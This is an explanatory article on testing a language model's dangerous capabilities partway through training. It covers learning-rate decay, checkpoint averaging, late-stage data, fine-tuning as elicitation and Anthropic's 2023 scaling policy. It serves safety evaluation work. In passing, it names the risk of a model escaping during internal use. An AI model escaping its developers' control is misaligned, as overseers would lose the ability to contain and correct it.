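# Testing a model's capabilities partway through a large training run

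## What a mid-run test is for, and why it can mislead

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer has it predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. Training covers trillions of tokens and takes weeks or months. At intervals, the training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model that anyone who has it can run, test or train further.

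Some developers test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or break into computer systems, before the training run ends. These mid-run evaluations should warn the developer while there is still time to stop the run or strengthen security. However, an unfinished model often scores lower than it would after a little more work, and even further below what the finished model will score.

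### The stages of a training run

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, releases the intermediate checkpoints and data of its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow a whole run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took about 56 days to go from the start of training to a tested reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors.

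Pretraining came first and took roughly 44 of those days, covering 5.5 trillion tokens. It gives a model fluency and broad knowledge. Mid-training then lasted a day and a half. In each of two parallel runs, the model still predicted the next token, but on 100 billion tokens that AI2 had selected for mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Training on long documents took about one more day. The result was a base model, which continues a text well but follows instructions unreliably.

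Post-training took the last nine days. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on example answers and learned the form users expect, in this case written-out reasoning followed by an answer. AI2 then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempted problems itself, and the training software reinforced whatever led to the attempts that passed a check. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after training on the pairs and 72.5% after RL. AI2 later extended the RL from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised the score to 78.1%. Ettinger and colleagues stopped there because they lacked compute, although performance had not yet levelled off, so even the end point of a run depends partly on the compute available.

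*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a paper on how training schedules affect later fine-tuning, has a compact notation for all this. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the finished model as

$$M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]]$$

which starts on the inside with random weights and applies pretraining, the mid-training stage and post-training in turn. A mid-run evaluation measures one of the inner terms, while the developer's worry extends to the whole expression.

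Training runs save checkpoints often. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of AI2's later training stages on a model with one billion weights. The software saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in mid-training and SFT, and every 200 steps in RL, and each stage began from the final checkpoint of the one before. The training loop also included 27 automatic tests, which the researchers switched off. Testing during a run is therefore ordinary practice. A serious test for dangerous capabilities takes more effort, since each checkpoint may need long expert work and some fine-tuning.

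How much an early checkpoint lacks depends on the model. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gave the same test to checkpoints from five Olmo runs. Each checkpoint wrote steps for 7,000 everyday goals, and a second model judged whether the steps contained a failure serious enough to prevent success. The scores are the percentages of answers without such a failure. For Olmo 3, "base model" includes the training on long documents.

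| Model | End of pretraining | Finished base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 10.4 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 17.7 | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 21.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 31.0 | 38.3 | 43.2 |

By the end of pretraining, the largest OLMo 2 model had seen about nine tenths of its training tokens but reached only 44% of its final score. The two Olmo 3 models had reached about 72% of theirs. A developer therefore has no fixed factor for converting an early score into a late one, even within one family of models. Formatting errors were not the main reason for the largest OLMo 2 model's low early score. It wrote the wrong number of steps in 3.3% of its answers before the mid-training stage and 2.7% after it, a change far too small to explain a doubled score. The test measured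 a harmless skill, writing household instructions, and a dangerous skill might develop on a different schedule.

The stages also interact. According to *PRISM*, a study of mid-training across several models, this stage raised mathematics scores by up to 30 points and made subsequent RL far more effective. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint may therefore bring out less than the same fine-tuning would later. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, reports that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, which an early checkpoint has not had.

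### Two meanings of "mid-training"

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a set of public commitments on catastrophic risk, used "mid-training evaluations" to mean evaluations at any time during training. "Mid-training" became a common name for a specific stage of training only later. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term was first seen in an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, but OpenAI was already using it that spring. In *Blog post of April2024*, a user of OpenAI's forum quoted a company text about "domain-specific mid-training" and asked what that was. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* also dates the concept to 2024 and mentions an earlier label, the "cool-down" step.

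The term "mid-training" is still used loosely. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found that one developer used it for adding multilingual data and long documents, and another for lowering the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and changing the data mixture. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, place the stage between general pretraining and SFT and give it three components: better data, smaller steps and longer documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes any phase between two training stages.

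The confusion matters in practice because the mid-training stage comes late in the run. In the Olmo 3 run, it began after about 44 of 56 days, so an evaluation at the halfway point would have come more than two weeks before it. From here on, "mid-training stage" means only the late part of pretraining that uses selected data, and "mid-run evaluation" means a test of an unfinished model, even where Anthropic's policy uses the older phrase.

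### Why developers test before the end

Developers have reason to test a model during training because it can pose risks before it reaches customers. Anthropic's policy separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, which it called containment risks. Thieves can steal weights from a company's servers long before any release. A malicious employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, can misuse a model internally. The policy also covers the possibility that a model with enough autonomy escapes during internal use.

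For these reasons Anthropic tied its security measures to training as well as to release. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 security measures working before it trained such a model, and to pause training if they weren't ready in time.

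The standard applies to a model that is dangerous at any stage of its training, for example after pretraining but before the fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It also covers abilities that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1% of the whole training. Someone who steals a checkpoint could train it further, and 1% of a large training budget buys a good deal of fine-tuning.

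The tests therefore have to include elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning. Too little elicitation, called under-elicitation, gives a result below what the model could achieve. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can currently prove an upper limit on a generative model's abilities. It committed to testing with elicitation techniques close to its best, since someone who stole the model might also be good at elicitation.

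Timing is also a problem, because a serious evaluation takes time and a model can cross a threshold between one test and the next. To address this, Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for improvements in method) and to set the warning level below the level of real concern, with a sixfold safety buffer between them.

### The 2023 passage on unfinished models

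In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledged that tests during a run may give low results for two reasons. Fine-tuning stages, some of them slow or expensive, have not yet taken place, and "performance may not scale linearly with compute in the midst of training". If performance did scale linearly, a developer could extrapolate the final score from a checkpoint. Because it may not, a modest score at the halfway point is compatible with either a modest finished model or a very capable one.

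The paragraph contains four responses, and Anthropic committed to some more firmly than others. It committed to partly fine-tuning the checkpoint before testing, and to relying on this together with the safety buffer. It expected to revise its procedures as it learned more, for instance by adjusting task difficulty to an unfinished model's limitations. At high safety levels, it "may transition" to full fine-tuning even for mid-run evaluations.

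That is a sensible list, but a thin one. The paragraph gives no amount for the fine-tuning and no method for adjusting the tasks. The buffer has to absorb whatever error remains, and nobody can judge whether a buffer is wide enough without an estimate of that error. Nor does Anthropic mention selected data late in pretraining, although in the OLMo 2 runs above the score rose more between the end of pretraining and the finished base model than it did in post-training. The policy did add one safeguard that does not depend on testing a checkpoint: before each run, staff would forecast the model's capabilities for the company's leaders. (Anthropic has rewritten the policy since, with a new version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and, by the update log that Anthropic keeps, version 3.2 in April 2026.)

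### How a false negative leads to the wrong decision

A false negative occurs when a model scores below the threshold although its real ability is above it. Anthropic discussed how harmlessness training can cause false negatives in finished products by making a model refuse a dangerous task it could carry out. A checkpoint from before that training is less likely to refuse. Its false negatives more often occur because it cannot yet work in the way the test requires.

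An invented case shows how much this can matter. It borrows the scoring rule that Anthropic set in 2023 for its tests of autonomy, in which a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and reaches the threshold if it passes half the tasks. Suppose that a developer has 20 such tasks, and that a certain checkpoint, after a few days of fine-tuning, would succeed in 10% of its attempts at each. Its chance of passing a task is then

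$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

which makes about 13 tasks out of 20, above the threshold of 10.

The developer is in a hurry and tests the checkpoint without the fine-tuning. The model has had no practice in issuing commands in the format that the test computer accepts, and four out of five attempts that would have succeeded break down on that account. The success rate per attempt drops from 10% to 2%, and the chance of passing a task to

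$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or about 4 tasks out of 20. The developer sees a result far below the threshold and continues training. Its new security system will not be ready for another two months. Until then its servers hold weights that a thief could bring to 13 tasks out of 20 with a few days' work, and each week of further training makes them more capable.

A false alarm has less serious consequences than a missed warning. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, a company without the safeguards for the next safety level pauses training after an alarm and investigates. If the test turns out to have been too cautious, the company writes a better one and resumes. If the company discovers that a model has already passed the next safety level, it must lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior executives have to consider deleting them.

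Fine-tuning the checkpoint before the test would have corrected the developer's mistake here, because the checkpoint already had the ability. It would help much less if the checkpoint could really do only 4 tasks and the model learned to do the rest in the last tenth of the run. The test result would then be accurate for that checkpoint, but the developer would be wrong to treat it as a prediction of what the finished model can do.

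## Learning rates that are still high and training data still to come

Besides lacking fine-tuning, a checkpoint from the middle of a run has two handicaps. The learning rate is still high, and the model has not seen the selected data and long documents that developers save for the end. Correcting for the learning rate takes some extra computation at most, but the missing data is harder to make up for.

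### Why a high learning rate raises the loss

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At each step, the training software takes a batch of text, computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate scales this move.

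A batch is only a small sample of the data, so every gradient is partly wrong. Early in a run this hardly matters, because the weights are far from any good solution and large steps get them closer sooner. Later, the weights approach a low point in the loss and overshoot it. As long as the learning rate stays high, they keep bouncing around that point without settling into it.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows how the size of the bounce depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, which is lowest at zero, and add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each gradient. After many steps the average loss settles at

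$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta a)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

instead of zero. Halving the learning rate roughly halves this excess. Real training has billions of weights and a more elaborate update rule, but the loss also drops when the learning rate comes down, and faster than the extra text alone would explain. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare the process to a slide: the model travels down it while swinging from one wall to the other, and decay shrinks the swings. A test in the middle of the run catches the model partway up a wall.

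How high the rate still is depends on the schedule. Both common schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs to its peak $\eta_{\max}$. The cosine schedule then lowers it along half a cosine wave,

$$\eta(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi (s - s_w)}{s_{\text{end}} - s_w}\right)$$

where $s$ is the current step, $s_w$ the last step of the warm-up and $s_{\text{end}}$ the last step of the run. Midway down the curve, the rate is half its peak. The developer has to fix the length of the run in advance, because the whole curve depends on it.

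Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) avoids this by holding the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowering it only in a final stretch. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 among several large models that used it. In NVIDIA's 25-trillion-token run for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the rate warmed up over the first 0.2 trillion tokens, stayed at its peak until 20 trillion, and then fell to a hundredth of that peak over the last 5 trillion. Any checkpoint between the warm-up and the 80% mark therefore had the full learning rate.

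### A formula for the size of the gap

Tissue and colleagues give a formula for the loss at any step $s$ of a run:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$L_0$, $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates up to step $s$ and stands for the distance travelled down the slide. $S_2$ measures how far the rate has fallen and how long ago:

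$$S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s} m_i, \qquad m_i = \lambda\, m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1} - \eta_i)$$

The factor $\lambda$, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, gives the decay a kind of momentum. Tissue and colleagues added it because the loss lagged behind changes in the learning rate. When the learning rate is constant, $S_2$ is zero and the last term vanishes.

For a model with 594 million weights and a peak rate of 0.0002, they obtained

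$$L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

from one run with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, each 20,000 steps long. The formula then predicted the losses of 60,000-step runs on other schedules with an average error of about 0.2%.

These constants allow a rough estimate of what a mid-run test misses. After 20,000 steps at the peak rate, $S_1$ is 4 and the predicted loss is about 2.83. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over the last 2,000 of those steps, $S_1$ shrinks to 3.8, but $S_2$ grows to 0.114 and the predicted loss is about 2.79. The difference is small, but a run that stayed at the peak rate would need about 30,000 steps, or 50% more, to reach the lower loss. The undecayed checkpoint therefore looks much less trained than it is if judged by loss alone.

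Tissue and colleagues found that the drop in loss from decaying the learning rate grew with the size of an ordinary language model and the number of steps. A developer who measured the drop on a small model and subtracted it from a large model's loss would therefore subtract too little. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a nearly constant improvement from decay, about 2.45%, but for models that learn to restore corrupted text rather than predict the next token.

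### Full runs against interrupted ones

Loss is only indirectly related to what a model can do, and one experiment measured the difference in test scores. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 small models for *EvoLM*, a study of how the stages of training affect one another. In a side experiment, they trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete cosine schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They don't state the model size for this comparison, but the scores of the full runs match those of the one-billion-weight models elsewhere in the paper.

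Each model was first tested on six multiple-choice tests of language and common sense. It was then fine-tuned on 100,000 worked mathematics examples, seeing each one once, and tested on the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the table below, "one try" is the percentage of problems the model solved with its single most likely answer, and "16 tries" is the percentage it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

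| Model | Multiple choice, before fine-tuning | Level 1, one try / 16 tries | Level 2, one try / 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 / 17.85 | 3.36 / 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 / 11.44 | 1.90 / 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 / 17.96 | 3.36 / 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 / 9.38 | 2.68 / 8.72 |

On the multiple-choice tests, the checkpoints trail by about a third of a point, which a developer would probably dismiss as noise. After identical fine-tuning, they solve between 16% and 48% fewer problems in 16 tries. So fine-tuning does not make up for the missing learning-rate decay, and a small gap on multiple-choice questions can coexist with a large one on harder work. The trend across checkpoints is also misleading, because after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solved fewer problems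 in 16 tries than the one at 20 billion.

The experiment has weaknesses. All the one-try scores are below 4%, so they differ by only a handful of problems. The runs also differed in more than decay. The long run spent its first 16 billion tokens warming up, so the checkpoint at 20 billion had barely reached the full learning rate. At 40 billion the rate was still about 94% of its peak, compared with 10% at the end of a full run. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to missing decay and data repetition, without separating the two. Repairing the checkpoints would have shown how much of the gap came from the learning rate, but they did not try this.

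### Decaying a copy of the checkpoint

The direct repair is to finish the schedule on a copy, often called a decay branch:

1. Copy the checkpoint along with the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that the training software keeps.
2. Continue training the copy while lowering its learning rate from the current value to nearly zero over a fixed number of tokens.
3. Test the copy.
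4. Let the main run carry on from the original checkpoint at the high rate.

Under WSD, the copy goes through the same learning rates as a run that the developer had planned to end at that point, so in that sense it is a finished run of the shorter length. It is also a good one, since Tissue and colleagues found that WSD runs reached a loss as low as cosine runs of the same length, or lower. But the copy lacks whatever the model would learn during the rest of the main run.

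The cost depends on the length of the decay. If the checkpoint has seen $T$ tokens and the decay is to make up a share $r$ of the branch's total, the decay needs

$$D = \frac{r}{1-r}\,T$$

tokens. Tissue and colleagues' formula puts the best share at about 10% to 20%, so a branch costs between a ninth and a quarter of the tokens seen so far. Halfway through a run of 25 trillion tokens, that is 1.4 to 3.1 trillion, or 6% to 12.5% of the whole budget. In Olmo 3's pretraining, a 10% branch from the halfway point would have needed about 306 billion tokens, or some two and a half days on AI2's cluster.

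Developers often settle for fewer tokens. In *WSM*, Tian and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and decayed it over another 400 billion, about 4% of the total. NVIDIA's estimate in *Nemotron 3 Super* assumes four branches during a run, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, for a total of about 4 trillion, or 16% of the budget.

A very short decay lowers the loss only slightly. In the worked example above, decay over 2,000 steps lowers the loss by 0.047 through the last term of the formula, but decay over 200 steps lowers it by only 0.008 because the loss has little time to respond. The length of the decay therefore matters if the budget is 1% of the training cost, the amount Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for further work on a model. In a run of 25 trillion tokens, 1% is roughly 250 billion tokens, which is half of NVIDIA's shorter branch but still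 about 10,000 steps at NVIDIA's batch size. A thief with this budget could probably obtain a good part of the improvement.

Decay may be a drawback if the developer wants to fine-tune the copy afterwards. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* argues that models fine-tune better without decay, though Qi and colleagues' result suggests the opposite. Until there is more evidence, a cautious developer would fine-tune both the raw checkpoint and the decayed copy, and use the higher score.

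### Averaging recent checkpoints

The cheaper repair needs no further training:

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals while the learning rate is high.
2. Take the most recent $N$ of them and average each weight across all $N$ copies.
3. Test the averaged model, and leave the main run alone.

If the weights are bouncing around a low point, their average lies closer to it than most of the individual checkpoints do. Tian and colleagues make the link with decay explicit. Suppose that a checkpoint $\theta_0$ and three later updates $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ produce four checkpoints in all. Their plain average is

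$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3$$

An equal average of checkpoints gives the latest updates the least weight, as a linearly falling learning rate would. Unequal averages can imitate other decay curves. The match is only approximate, because a model trained with a falling learning rate would reach different parameters and so receive different updates.

ByteDance's Seed team tested checkpoint averaging at scale in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaging raised the score of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6. To compare averaging with real decay, the team split a run of the smaller model at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both versions for another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay. The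 averages of the constant-rate checkpoints clearly beat the decayed model at first, but later the two were comparable.

Other developers report results of the same order. Tian and colleagues split their run at 10.2 trillion tokens and gave both branches 400 billion tokens of selected data. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their tests and the best decayed one 62.67. NVIDIA found that averages beat the raw checkpoints by 2 to 4 points over 12 tests while the learning rate was at its peak. That figure is somewhat inflated, because NVIDIA tried three averaging windows at each point and reported the best. Averaging over 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did no better than real decay of the same length, and the advantage over raw checkpoints mostly disappeared during the final decay, as the bouncing explanation predicts. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026),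 averaging at the end of the decay also brought only small gains, and those were in German.

Averages also make a trend easier to see. *MaP* (2025) measured how consistently scores on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, rose during training. The rank correlation was 0.579 for single checkpoints and 0.845 for averages of four.

Averaging checkpoints works worst early in a run. After 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the newest checkpoint, because the weights were still changing fast when the older ones were saved. The best spacing was also wider for larger models, at about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-weight model and about 80 billion for the 100-billion-weight one. At the wider spacing, an average of ten checkpoints spans about 720 billion tokens of training.

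There is little excuse for a safety test to skip averaging checkpoints. NVIDIA has used averages to track the quality of its models throughout whole training runs, most recently the 20-trillion-token run of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A thief who copied the last ten checkpoints could also average them without any further training. A developer that tests only the raw checkpoint therefore underestimates the capabilities available from the checkpoints it has already saved.

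### Data that arrives late

Neither repair gives the model knowledge from data it has not yet seen. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model with 7.4 billion weights from Zhongguancun Academy and its partner institute, shows how much difference that data can make. General pretraining covered 4.19 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. The mid-training stage added 600 billion tokens, an eighth of the total, with more mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. To follow progress, the team gave several checkpoints the same brief round of fine-tuning before testing them.

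| Test, after the fine-tuning probe | End of general pretraining | End of the mid-training stage |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

After training on seven eighths of its tokens, the model scored less than half as high in mathematics as it later would. In tests without fine-tuning, it had gained only 2.6 points on MMLU and 2.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, over the last 1.7 trillion tokens of general pretraining. Extrapolating from those gains would have suggested little further improvement.

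The team acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The last probe went through the fine-tuning data three times and the earlier ones twice. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes, up to about eight, raise scores on the kind of task in the fine-tuning data, so the third pass explains some of the rise, but it is unlikely to account for a doubling. The learning rate in the mid-training stage was also half what it had been before.

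Part of the 28-point rise in MMLU scores probably also reflects a change in how the probe affected the model, rather than knowledge gained in the mid-training stage. Without any fine-tuning, checkpoints from the end of general pretraining averaged 59.5% on a subset of MMLU, well above the 44% after the probe, although the two tests may have used different questions or prompts.

Qi and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on mathematics problems after 160 billion tokens of pretraining, and it solved 6.04% of a cleaned version of GSM8K. A copy that first trained on another 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text solved 21.01% after the same fine-tuning. The copy had seen more tokens in total, but the result agrees with ZGCM-1 in direction and rough size. Small amounts of data can also affect scores. NVIDIA reran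 the last 100 billion tokens of an earlier model's training with only 0.2 billion tokens of new programming exercises mixed in, and three coding scores rose by 1 to 2 points.

Developers often introduce the late data just as they begin to decay the learning rate. In the run for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA switched to better data at 80% of the tokens, the same point at which the learning rate began to fall. The rise in scores at the end of such a run therefore has two causes, and their effects can't be separated afterwards. A stronger test would be to run the decay branch on the selected data, as Tian and colleagues did with both of their branches. The branch then previews the effect of the late data as well as that of the low learning rate. This works only if the developer has that data ready by the time of the test, and the branch will still lack any data the developer collects or generates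 later.

### Long documents and agent tasks

Long-context training usually comes last, and it matters most for agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent has to keep the instructions, its commands and the output of those commands in its context, the text it can take in at once. Models tend to become unreliable when the context is longer than any they trained on.

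NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on sequences of 8,192 tokens until the final phase. In the terminal tasks that *ZGCM-1* describes, three long replies from the computer would exceed that length. Each reply can run to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, and an agent may take up to 64 steps. The software-engineering examples that the ZGCM-1 team kept, each a complete record of an agent at work, ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

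A model tested mid-run on hacking or self-replication may therefore fail at the fourth command for a reason unrelated to those skills. Early scores on agent tasks deserve less trust than early scores on knowledge questions, because a question about virology, for example, fits in a few hundred tokens and avoids this problem. Models also practice acting as agents in the late stages of training. The ZGCM team raised the share of agent data from 1.5% in the part with 16,000-token sequences to 3.3% in the 256,000-token part, which included records of long tasks.

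Long-context training takes few tokens. NVIDIA's long-context phase used 51 billion, about 0.2% of the run, most of them in sequences of about a million tokens. The ZGCM team tried a version with 10 billion tokens at a length of 64,000 and 20 billion at 256,000. Long sequences take more computation per token, but the phase probably still fits within Anthropic's 1%. The team also reports that, after mid-training, fine-tuning on examples of moderate length was enough to bring out agent behaviour at 256,000 tokens. A developer that wants to know what its half-trained model could do as an agent can therefore add a brief long-context phase to the decay branch, after the learning rate has come down, and test that copy.

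## What incomplete fine-tuning hides

Even after a developer lowers a checkpoint's learning rate and trains it on the late data and long documents, it is still a base model. It continues text instead of answering questions, so it can fail a test item even when it has the knowledge required.

### How a base model fails items it could answer

A document that begins with a question may continue with the answer or with more questions. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI on training a model with 30 billion weights, gives an example from a pilot run. When a user asked for a dinner recommendation, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense, then started solving it. The team traced this behavior to badly filtered training data, so a run with better-filtered data would show it less.

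Even a model that attempts the question may put the answer in the wrong form. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tested the base model OLMo-1B on four sets of sentence pairs, where the answer is a short label such as "yes". The model scored zero on all four when it wrote freely. Those zeros hid a large difference between two of the sets, which appeared when Sun and Dredze compared only the probabilities the model gave to the permitted labels. The model scored 32.7% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, about what guessing among three labels would give. It scored 96.4% on STS-B, a test of similarity in meaning, though a lopsided set of labels can produce such a score without much understanding.

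Base models also have trouble stopping. Given only the words "New Example:", the pilot model in *No Second Run* produced one division problem after another until it reached its length limit. A grader that takes the last number in the output would score the answer to a problem the model had made up. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, measured a related failure in a small mathematics model. On 146 of the 395 problems that the model rarely solved, more than a quarter of its attempts never reached a final answer in the required box.

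Small errors compound when a model uses tools. An agent that writes 95% of its commands in the correct format, and cannot recover from a faulty one, has only a $0.95^{40}$ chance, or about 13%, of completing a task of 40 commands, even if it always knows what to do next. *No Second Run* reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero after 120 steps of fine-tuning and 8.76% after 1,922 steps. The team's own model scored 26.95% after 30 steps, probably in part because its pretraining had included records of agents at work.

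Finally, a base model has had little training in long reasoning. It tends to commit to an answer early, while a fine-tuned model works through the steps and may correct a mistake. The new model in *No Second Run* scored 73.20% on MATH-500 as a base model and 98.40% after SFT on 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% of its pretraining total. The second test also allowed answers twice as long. On the easier GSM8K, where a few lines of working are enough, the score rose only from 92.80% to 95.75%, though it had little room to rise.

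### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the weights already hold, or it can teach a new one. The difference matters for security. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching an ability that the model lacks takes more work, and the amount is easier to predict. Before fine-tuning, a model with the hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score.

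The training method also does not show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT and RL can each do either. SFT on good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

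Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much a model absorbs from the fine-tuning data. Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ be the average loss of the fully fine-tuned model on new examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

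Suppose two checkpoints each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, for a loss of 1 bit per answer (using base-2 logarithms), and both end at 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 after 20 examples, so it absorbs 20 × 0.8 = 16 bits. The second improves evenly over all 1,000 examples, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 bits. Tests before and after training would show no difference between them, but the first looks much more like a model that already had the ability.

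A developer can compute this number of bits from the logs of an ordinary fine-tuning run and a set of held-out examples. The number is a matter of degree, so it doesn't sharply separate hidden abilities from new ones. Donoway and colleagues, who work with definitions and toy models, give two reasons to interpret it carefully. Learning the answer format causes a quick early drop in loss that is unrelated to the ability. A single example can also rule out many possible rules at once, so a model may learn a new ability as quickly as it recovers a hidden one.

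Researchers often judge whether RL has taught a model to solve new problems by comparing its results on one try and on many tries. If RL raises the share of problems the model solves on one try, but not the share it solves at least once in many tries, it has only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Duan cites comparisons that found mostly this, and others in which prolonged RL extended what the model could solve. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found both results in one model. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to its checkpoints. Without prior SFT, RL raised both the one-try and 32-try scores on GSM8K. After SFT, RL raised the one-try score but lowered the 32-try score.

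As early as 4 billion tokens into training, RL raised the one-try score from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs on early checkpoints failed to improve and Bansal and colleagues left those out of the figure. They conclude that RL on a bare checkpoint expands what the model can do. But 32 tries is a weak test of whether an ability is missing. If a checkpoint solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of solving it in 32. Once RL has raised the rate to one in ten, the chance is about 97%, and the ability looks new. The RL also rewarded the correct answer format, which may account for part of the gain.

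When testing for a dangerous capability, it is more useful to know how much it costs to bring the capability out than to know its category. The 1% allowance in Anthropic's 2023 policy is a limit on that cost.

### Progress that shows only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze provided early evidence that pretraining can improve a model without changing its base scores. They fine-tuned eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B, the last being the finished base model, separately on four tasks: summarising news, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. Training consisted of three passes over 6,000 examples per task. In a second experiment, they trained the checkpoints on a general set of instructions. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning, with four worked examples in each prompt.

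The test sets fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending to a story, base scores rose early in pretraining and then levelled off. On others, including MNLI and the summaries, base scores stayed flat from the first checkpoint to the last. The table gives the average gain from fine-tuning in each group, on a 100-point scale.

| Pretraining step | Tasks that improved during pretraining | Tasks that stayed flat |
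|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 592,000 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Finished base model | −0.5 | 29.0 |

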